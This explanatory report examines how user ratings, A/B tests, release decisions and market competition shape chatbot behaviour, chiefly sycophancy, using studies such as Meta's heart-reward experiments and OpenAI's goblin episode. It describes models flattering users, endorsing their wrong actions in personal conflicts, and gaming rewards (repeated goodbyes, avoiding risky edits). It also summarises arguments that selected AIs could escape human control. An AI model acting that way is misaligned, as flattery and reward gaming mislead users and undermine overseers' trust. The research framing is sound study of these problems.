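# Commercial Selection and the Behaviour of Deployed Language Models: The Evidence

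## How user reactions reach a model's behaviour

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large number of examples and that a company has then trained further to hold a conversation. Companies record users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers shown side by side, how long they keep chatting, whether they come back and whether they pay. They use these records to train models and to decide which version to release. Since people often enjoy hearing that they are right, some researchers and users worry about sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. When people reward a chatbot for pleasing them, does the market change how chatbots behave, and how quickly?

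Commercial selection is the process by which a model behaviour spreads or disappears because of its effect on ratings, usage, revenue or market share. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how a system adapts to its environment, and names training as the most salient one for today's AI. Commercial selection works partly through training and partly through business decisions that leave the model's weights unchanged.

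### From one message to a changed model

A model gains most of its knowledge in a long first stage of training on text. Post-training then teaches it how to respond to users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The company first trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score each response, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the final model's behaviour.

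*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how Meta turned users' reactions into a score. For example, a user might thank the company's chatbot, Meta AI, at the end of a chat, receive a warm wish for a day full of joy, and mark that reply with a heart. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Meta's team collected a million replies from live conversations, choosing them so that a tenth had hearts, and trained a small language model to estimate how likely any reply was to earn one. This estimator, called a reward model, uses what it learned from those hearts to score replies that nobody has rated.

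The team then used that score to train the main model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one that scored highest. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. One round took one to two days on 256 high-end chips.

Hearts were only one of three signals. The helpfulness score came from preference data, which records which of two responses people chose. The standard method gives each response a score r and sets the chance that people prefer response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores one point higher, the chance that people prefer it is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is training a model against a reward learned from people's preferences in this way. Traditionally,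 those people are annotators who follow the company's guidelines. Han and colleagues wanted to use feedback from ordinary users because annotators may not share users' priorities. That is a fair point, but it also means the feedback is no longer held to a written standard, since users can send a heart simply because they enjoyed the reply.

Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The version with weight 0.1 drew 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline, and the version with weight 0.3 drew 28 percent more. The replies became more cheerful,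 but also more likely to end the conversation, because people tend to leave hearts when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent at weight 0.1 and 2.8 percent at weight 0.3. In some chats, the version with weight 0.3 said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent at weight 0.1 and 16 percent at weight 0.3.

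Companies can also change a model's behaviour without any training, by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality, for example, came partly from system prompt instructions to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. A new system prompt can take effect the same day. In April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, OpenAI first changed the system prompt and then withdrew the update.

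### Four routes from the market to the model

The heart experiment illustrates the most direct route, which is training on users' ratings. The users who react and the engineers who decide which reactions count, and how heavily, do the selecting, and together they are not representative of everybody. At Meta, the hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, but the resulting reward shaped the model's tone in general.

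User reactions can change a model's behaviour very quickly. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer on what users do with its suggestions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report shipping a new version as often as every five hours. In one A/B test, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Side effects can appear just as quickly. At one point Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward.

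User reactions also matter when managers and engineers use test results to choose among candidate versions before a release. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta ran seven-day A/B tests, typically with 10 percent of traffic in each arm, and measured how many people engaged (breadth) and how much they engaged (depth). It released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

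A release test can favour pleasing behaviour even in a model that was never trained on user ratings. Han and colleagues checked their heart predictor against ten past versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts those versions received. They recommend using the predictor, alongside other checks, to decide whether to release a model. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls choosing among existing variants Darwinian and passing learned improvements on to later models Lamarckian. A company that only chooses among variants is limited to what its training happened to produce, whereas training on ratings can create behaviour that nobody proposed, such as the serial goodbyes.

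A slower choice is whether to keep, restore or retire a model already in use. Executives make it under pressure from usage figures and customer complaints. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying subscribers said they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It scheduled the model's final retirement for February 2026, by which time only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. OpenAI credits that feedback with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so a trait can persist in later models after the one that made it popular is retired. The time a model stays in use varies a lot. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, whereas GPT-5.1 arrived in November 2025 and left in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

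Finally, customers can move to a competitor. This changes the mix of models that people talk to without directly changing any model, though rivals may copy whatever seems to be winning. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer versions from rivals. The half-life was nine weeks in programming and 29 weeks in role-play, where a model's character presumably matters more. These buyers can switch by editing one line of code, so the figures describe the customers who can move most easily. Among consumers, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82 percent of 170 active users had used two or more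 models in the past six months. They recruited largely through technology forums, so most people probably use fewer models.

### A habit, a persona and a value

"What chatbots are like" includes their surface habits, personas and values, which can change independently. A surface habit is a recurring word or gesture. A persona is the recognisable character a chatbot presents through its tone, warmth, humour and manner. For a model, a value is what it consistently prioritises in its answers when two aims conflict, such as telling the truth and keeping the user happy.

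OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a reward for one trait can produce an unintended habit that spreads beyond it. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage that personality. The signal favoured replies with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. The habit then spread to replies where the personality was switched off. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. None of this suggests that the models' values had shifted.

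Evidence that users reward one form of sycophancy, such as compliments, does not yet show that they reward another, such as agreement with falsehoods. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim although it answers a neutral question correctly, from praise, where it tells the user how brilliant they are. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerated the quality of what users had produced, and notes that a model can praise without agreeing. However, Meta's heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so this signal favoured cheerfulness and did little to protect accuracy.

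Studies of sycophancy can also disagree because they measure different behaviour under the same name. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five ways of testing for it, from asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer to using a second model as a judge. None of the studies they reviewed asked people whether they found the replies sycophantic, and some of the tests may not distinguish sycophancy from ordinary personalisation.

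### What would count as evidence

In a convincing case of commercial selection, versions of a model or competing models differ in some trait, the trait itself brings commercial success, and the models the company later deploys change as a result. Biologists require something similar before they attribute a change in a population to natural selection.

Each of Meta's two studies supplies part of this evidence. The heart experiment gives strong evidence of variation and of its link to success, because the three versions differed only in one weight. But it was an A/B test, which does not establish what the company later released to everyone. Nie and colleagues do document deployment. Over fifteen versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent while engagement grew. Their evidence for a link between the two is weaker, because the release tests compared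 whole versions and some of the gain in engagement came from other changes. Adding image generation on request, for example, raised the breadth of engagement by 1.7 percent in its own test. Positive sentiment may have contributed to the growth in engagement or only risen alongside it.

Other causes can produce the same pattern. A company may deliberately make its chatbot warm because its designers think a chatbot should be warm. This is hard to distinguish from selection when the designers are guessing what will sell. Another possible cause is training error, and the goblins are a clear example. That trait spread across several releases for reasons unrelated to demand, and OpenAI began to investigate after users complained that the model was overfamiliar.

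Capability is the easiest explanation to overlook. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in measured capability multiplies a version's market share by about fifteen, so any personality that ships with a much better model will look commercially successful. In the experiments of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants preferred newer models to older ones, but those who got a deliberately more sycophantic version rated it slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on the rating scale. Greater sycophancy therefore does not explain the preference for newer models. However, the study acknowledges that companies may have already tuned their models to the level of sycophancy users like best, in which case users would not want more.

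### Strength and speed

The strength of selection has two parts: how much success a trait brings, and how much the trait then changes in deployed models. Animal breeders separate the same two quantities because a large advantage in the chosen parents can still produce a small change in the offspring. In language models, a small advantage can produce a large change. In Meta's data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart, a difference of only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. After training with the heaviest weight on hearts, such replies were almost four times as common as before. Formal models of training explain how a weak preference can produce a large shift, but the size of the shift also depends on the weight engineers choose, and with a weight of zero the hearts would have had no influence on training.

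Speed is the time from a signal to a deployed change. It includes collecting reactions, training, testing and release, so it depends most on the slowest stage. Cursor completes all four stages in about five hours. At Meta, training took a day or two, but how soon users of its AI characters got a new version depended on a seven-day test and a roughly monthly release cycle.

Undoing a change in a model's behaviour also takes time. OpenAI first clearly noticed the goblin references in November 2025, but found their cause only after they increased further in GPT-5.4, which it launched before retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026. By then GPT-5.5 was already training on data that contained the creature words. The references reappeared when employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company had to suppress them with a written instruction.

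## Why a weak preference for agreement can become a strong tendency

If people choose the more agreeable of two replies about six times in ten, a model that learns from their choices may agree only slightly more often than before, or almost always. The outcome depends on how training converts choices into scores, and scores into behaviour.

### From choices to scores to behaviour

The standard rule for turning people's choices into scores, in which the gap between two scores sets the chance that people prefer one response to the other, is called the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Turned around, it gives the gap between the scores of responses A and B that explains a win rate w, the share of comparisons that A wins:

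r_A − r_B = ln(w / (1 − w))

A win rate of 90 percent, for example, corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. The predicted choices depend only on these gaps, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

Training then uses the scores to change the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's replies and is zero if nothing has changed. Engineers include the penalty because the reward model learned from replies like those of the starting model, and its scores are less reliable for very different ones. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from its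 starting point to increase the reward.

The best solution has a simple form. Suppose training shifts a little probability from one reply to another. The model gains the difference in reward but pays a larger penalty. At the optimum no such shift can help, and this is true only when r − β ln(new probability / old probability) has the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives:

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

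Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula as the starting point for a family of newer training methods. Those methods follow Rafailov and colleagues, who used the formula in reverse to train a model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. The formula therefore applies to these methods too.

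Now sort the replies into those that agree with the user and those that don't, and suppose for simplicity that all the replies in a group have the same score. The two formulas then combine into one:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (w / (1 − w))^(1/β)

The exponent is what makes a weak preference powerful. Halving β squares the effect of people's preference on the odds.

### An illustration

In this illustration, a hypothetical model agrees with the user in 30 percent of its replies. When two replies differ in how agreeable they are, people choose the more agreeable one 58.9 percent of the time, a figure derived from the Chatbot Arena votes analysed in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The odds that the more agreeable reply wins are 0.589 / 0.411, or 1.43, which makes the reward gap about 0.36.

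The starting odds of agreement are 30 to 70, or 0.43. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.43, and agreement rises to about 38 percent. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the starting odds by 1.43 to the tenth power, which is about 36.5, and agreement rises to about 94 percent. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a model that initially agrees only 1 percent of the time.

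| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 47% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 72% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 36.5 | 94% | 27% |

People's preference is the same in every row. In this simple case, the preference determines whether agreement rises or falls, and the optimisation pressure determines by how much. If people had an equally slight preference against agreement, choosing the more agreeable reply 41.1 percent of the time, training with β = 0.1 would have cut agreement from 30 percent to about 1 percent.

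The pressure can also build up over several releases. If a company trains each version from the previous one and users' preference stays the same, every round multiplies the odds of agreement again. Ten cautious rounds with β = 1 lead to the same 94 percent as one aggressive round with β = 0.1. A penalty that keeps each release close to the last therefore puts no limit on the total drift.

Outsiders who know only β cannot tell how strong the pressure is, because the pressure also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The pressure from any one signal also rises with the weight given to it, and Meta varied that weight for hearts.

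Meta's results also suggest that real training can fall well short of the ideal optimum. Under the formula, tripling the weight on hearts should triple the exponent. Based on the increase at the lighter weight, about 14 percent of replies should contain "bye" at the heavier weight, but Meta observed 2.8 percent. Meta's training method may partly explain the difference, because learning from the best of four replies can make a rare behaviour at most four times as common in one pass. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating what sustained pressure could do than for predicting the result of a particular training run.

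### When training drifts toward agreement

Real replies differ in much more than whether they agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case where agreeing replies can have any mixture of scores. In its prompts, the user holds a false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. A model's sycophancy is its chance of endorsing the false belief, averaged over these prompts.

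Their first result is an exact condition for drift. For a given prompt:

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Here it is calculated over the replies that the starting model would write. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty, so their formulas multiply by β instead of dividing.) Agreement rises if agreeing replies are over-represented among high-reward replies, and falls if they are under-represented.

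Under weak pressure, agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter most and can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, scores 2. With β = 1, a model that starts at 30 percent agreement rises to about 42 percent. Under the stronger pressure of β = 0.1, it writes the excellent correction nearly every time, and agreement almost disappears. The rule that preference sets the direction therefore doesn't always hold, but it is safe when pressure is weak or when the scores of the two groups are spread in a similar way.

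The starting model also matters, because this kind of training can only amplify replies that the model already sometimes writes. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly vanishes when a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. That seems right for weak pressure but too optimistic for strong pressure, since in the illustration a model that began at 1 percent still reached 27 percent.

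### How biased comparisons produce a biased reward

Agreeing replies can earn higher reward scores if people tend to prefer them to correcting ones. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore define bias as the average, over such mixed pairs, of ln(w / (1 − w)), where w is the probability that people pick the agreeing reply. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices exactly, the average reward gap equals this bias. Otherwise, a positive bias guarantees a positive gap only when the bias is large compared with the model's error.

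Light training can make a model agree less even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons, because lopsided defeats weigh heavily on the average reward. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the tenth is absurd and wins only 1 percent of the time, people choose agreement in 54 percent of pairs. Yet the average reward for agreeing is slightly lower than for correcting. An overall win rate such as 58.9 percent therefore suggests that a reward favours agreement but does not establish it.

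People might favour agreement because a supportive reply feels kinder, even when they don't share the belief. They might also share the misconception and pick the reply that matches it. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it. It matters for commercial feedback because a paid annotator can rate replies to a stranger's question, whereas someone who clicks thumbs-up in a chat is nearly always rating a reply to their own. If the conjecture holds, replacing annotators with users, as Meta's team wanted to do, would make rewards more sycophantic.

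Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a hesitant wrong guess or the challenge "Are you sure?" after an answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with three public reward models trained on human choices. The correcting replies scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent. That share was similar for the smallest reward model and for one more than ten times its size. Style may explain some of the preference for agreement, because the instructions that produced agreement also produced an encouraging tone, and the comparison did not control for tone or length.

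They then tested whether the reward model's lean toward agreement predicts behaviour. A separate model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward leaned toward agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports the central prediction, though the test only selected among finished replies and did not change the model that wrote them. To examine the effect of training, they compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards, which agrees with the theory but is a single case.

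Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest amount that stops agreement from rising above its starting level, and prove that, among all models that meet this limit, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. In the illustration, this amount is 0.36, equal to the reward gap, and agreement would stay at 30 percent. The correction prevents amplification but does not remove the model's initial sycophancy. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement with falsehoods, and training may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing. They have not yet trained a model using this correction.

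*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training added surprisingly little sycophancy. The study measured three open models at each stage of training on three tests of sycophancy. Before any preference training, when the models had only learned from text and imitated example answers, they already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. According to a measure of the models' internal activity, the replies marked as better in the preference data did lean toward sycophancy in all three models, so the data could have pushed them in that direction, but the effect was small and inconsistent.

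These were fairly small research models that nobody was releasing to win users, so their results are weak evidence about a company that trains hard on ratings. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the example data came from commercial models that had themselves been through preference training. A preference for agreement could therefore pass from one company's users to another developer's model by imitation. Still, the findings are evidence against the claim that people's votes are the main source of sycophancy everywhere.

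### The same arithmetic for versions and products

The condition for drift is a special case of an older result. George Price derived his equation in London while reworking W. D. Hamilton's theory of how natural selection acts among relatives. In words, the average of a trait in a population changes for two reasons: members with more of the trait may leave more successors, and successors may differ from the members they came from. In symbols:

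Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a member's trait, w now stands for its success in leaving successors, Δz is the change in the trait from a member to its successors, and E and a bar both mark averages over members. The first term measures selection and the second, change in transmission. If the population is a model's possible replies and their success is e^(r/β), the first term is the drift formula that Shapira and colleagues found. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the connection to many other learning algorithms.

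The equation also applies to candidate versions of one model. Suppose a company tests three versions that agree with users' false claims 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time, and releases the third because users liked it best. Selection has raised the average by ten points, from 30 to 40 percent. If engineers then edit the system prompt and bring the released version down to 36 percent, the transmission term is minus four points. Any rise above 40 percent would have to come from the next round of training.

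Rival products usually differ more from one another than candidate versions do, but customers switch slowly. Suppose two chatbots each have half the market, and they agree with false claims 20 and 40 percent of the time. Over some period the more agreeable one gains 10 percent more users while the other keeps the same number. The average rate across users rises only from 30 to about 30.5 percent. If the company that is falling behind then makes its own chatbot agree 25 percent of the time, the average rises another 2.4 points, about five times as much as it did from the shift in users. If these numbers are typical, imitation can change a market quickly even when few people switch. A company could also reverse the change quickly. If the leader cut its rate from 40 to 30 percent, the average would fall by more than switching and imitation together had raised it.

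The covariance in the Price equation measures whether agreeableness and growth go together, not whether one causes the other. If the more agreeable chatbot grew because it was better at writing code, the covariance would be just as positive, and agreeableness would have spread without causing the growth. The covariance can also be negative, for example among customers who lose money when a model approves their mistakes.

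### Does competition choose the traits?

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applied this reasoning to the whole industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection requires that members of a population vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread more than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Later systems can resemble earlier ones without literal copying, because developers reuse data and designs and imitate competitors. For example, Google's Chrome browser won so many users that Microsoft built its new browser on the same technology.

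Hendrycks expected sycophancy to be among the traits that could spread this way. People who reward a model for being right can only reward what they believe is right, so they also reward errors that match their own. He also predicted that charming or funny systems would win people's affection and that people would protest against their removal, as some subscribers did when OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. His main conclusion, a much stronger claim, is that competition will favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. He argues that such systems could eventually escape human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument more briefly.

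The three conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's list of things that evolve includes car designs, musical genres and legal systems. Showing that selection acts on chatbots therefore establishes very little about how strongly it acts. Hendrycks accepts that the remaining question is intensity, which depends on how fast systems adapt, how many variants there are and how fierce the competition is. In an appendix, he also adopts a stricter condition from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that the trait must itself help to cause the success. A passenger trait fails this condition, which is also the hardest to check from outside a company.

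The main objection is that developers, unlike nature, can look ahead. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith to argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less so the more someone directs it from above. Boudry accepts in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that selection works in software as well as in living things, but he disputes where it leads. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he prefers to compare it with the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and he argues that developers can select for helpfulness in the same way, even in a competitive race.

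This is a good reply to the prediction that machines will seek power, but a much weaker reply to the prediction that they will flatter. Friendliness and obedience are similar to sycophancy, and developers who keep whichever models please users may get models that do little else. Foresight helps only if developers can distinguish pleasing behaviour from useful behaviour, and users' ratings do not separate the two.

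Developers can also reverse a change deliberately, unlike natural selection, and more easily than a breeder can. They can keep the old weights, rewrite a system prompt in a day or change the reward, as Cursor's engineers did when their model began to avoid risky edits. But someone first has to notice the trait and want to remove it. OpenAI's months-long experience with the goblins shows that even a harmless and highly visible habit can persist through several releases.

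Hendrycks answers that developers do choose, but under pressure, and that most of their choices reflect what keeps them competitive. A company that removes a popular trait may lose customers to one that keeps it. Removing anything becomes even harder once people depend on the system. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, and suggests that nearly all commercial AI development could count as natural selection.

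The argument is hard to test when stated that broadly. Competition can explain why a company adds flattery that users like, and also why it removes flattery that users complain about. The two sides make different predictions only when the trait is still commercially beneficial. If developers' foresight is strong, some companies will give up a measured gain in ratings or usage because they judge the behaviour bad for users, and will keep to that decision even as their rivals do the opposite. If Hendrycks is right, such decisions will be rare, or the companies that make them will soon reverse them or lose ground to competitors.

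## Do people prefer flattering answers?

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested five AI assistants for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. All five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. To find out why, they examined records of people choosing between two responses, and found that a response was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's views. People, and models trained to predict their choices, also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

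This became the standard explanation of sycophancy, probably because it is simple. Training on people's choices could produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody intended to build one. But "more likely" could mean a slight preference or a strong one, and a good answer will also match the user's views whenever the user is right.

### What people's votes show

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to separate these possibilities using three datasets of people's choices between responses. Chatbot Arena, the public site now called LMArena, collects users' votes between two anonymous responses. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, which was meant to capture differences in values, people in five countries chose among four responses.

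A language model graded each response on a scale from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). It also labelled whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, its labels matched the human majority's 92 percent of the time. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Net gap |
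|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

A pair is "equally agreeable" if both responses got the same grade, even if the voter preferred one of them. These pairs can't show whether people prefer agreement, so we leave them out. In Chatbot Arena, 28.4 + 19.8 = 48.2 percent of pairs remain, and the more agreeable response won 28.4 / 48.2 = 58.9 percent of them. We used this win rate earlier to illustrate how training amplifies a preference. The same calculation gives 58.8 percent for HH-RLHF and 52.5 percent for Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF therefore show practically the same preference, and their net gaps differ only because Chatbot Arena has more pairs with equal grades.

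Much of this preference is harmless, because people are right to prefer agreement when their claim is correct. For valid factual claims, the net gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people's choices teach models to flatter.

That is reasonable for the datasets as a whole, but Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points when they had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. This gap was larger than in any other category the study lists. In HH-RLHF it was only 3.4 points, and in Community Alignment people preferred the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. The Chatbot Arena figure may rest on only slightly more than 100 comparisons, the study's threshold for listing a category. The result still matters because Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three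 datasets to commercial feedback, with ordinary users picking whichever answer they like.

The difference fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favour agreement most when they rate replies to their own messages, but it is not a test of it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to raters. The effect of stakes is also inconsistent. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A company that asks paid workers to judge helpfulness may therefore get a quite different signal from one that counts its users' votes.

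Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these votes, so they measured the pressure toward agreement but not its effect on a model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that training research models on preference data added little sycophancy.

### Approval in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what chatbots tell people who ask for advice about a quarrel, and how those people react. People in this position care about the answer and usually hope to hear that they were right, whereas someone voting between two responses takes only a moment and may not care much about the answer.

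Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers. Their preprint (2025) lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven with downloadable weights. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The human advisers were newspaper-style columnists or people who wrote popular Reddit comments. On 3,027 requests for advice, they endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time.

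The article's summary states that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This almost certainly means 49 percentage points, though the article only uses a percent sign. The article's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline of 39 percent, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reads those labels as 38 to 55 percentage points. The article gives the average difference for these requests as 48. If that is in percentage points, the models endorsed users about 87 percent of the time, more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 49 percent would put the models at about 58 percent.

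These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which left only 885 of 3,027 replies for the typical model. The 87 percent therefore describes only what models do when they take a side.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. Some of this may be honest disagreement, because Reddit's verdict is not always obvious. In a later study by Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, participants read posts from the same forum that both Reddit and a language model had judged against the poster. They thought the poster was not in the wrong 27 percent of the time.

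Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether users favour a chatbot that approves of them. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the actions of half these people as reasonable and morally acceptable, and those of the other half as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

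In the live conversations, people who received approval from the chatbot rated its responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they were more likely to return with similar questions, by 0.61 points. Their trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity was 8 to 9 percent higher. They also became about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

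People who got the approving version did not seem to notice that the chatbot was taking their side. In written comments after the conversation, 7 percent of them described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 percent of those who got the disapproving version. This matters for commercial selection because users can only rate a chatbot lower for sycophancy if they recognise it.

The experiment compared two extremes, though. The approving version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots did, while the disapproving version had instructions to condemn whatever users had done. The results show, unsurprisingly, that people prefer an ordinary chatbot to one that always criticises them, but not how many users a company would lose by making its chatbot a little more frank. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version in the experiment, and found that people often took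 neutral replies as approval anyway.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o, one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. GPT-4o tends to affirm by default, so a second step removed affirming language from the neutral version's replies. Five hundred people discussed a personal situation with each version for three turns, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to.

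The sycophantic version received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected from random choice. The study's test statistic implies that the other two received roughly 25 and 20 percent. If the Bradley-Terry rule also holds for choices among three options, people would choose the sycophantic version over either of the others about 70 percent of the time in a head-to-head comparison. That is a stronger preference than the 58.9 percent in Chatbot Arena, perhaps because these conversations were personal and the chatbots differed more.

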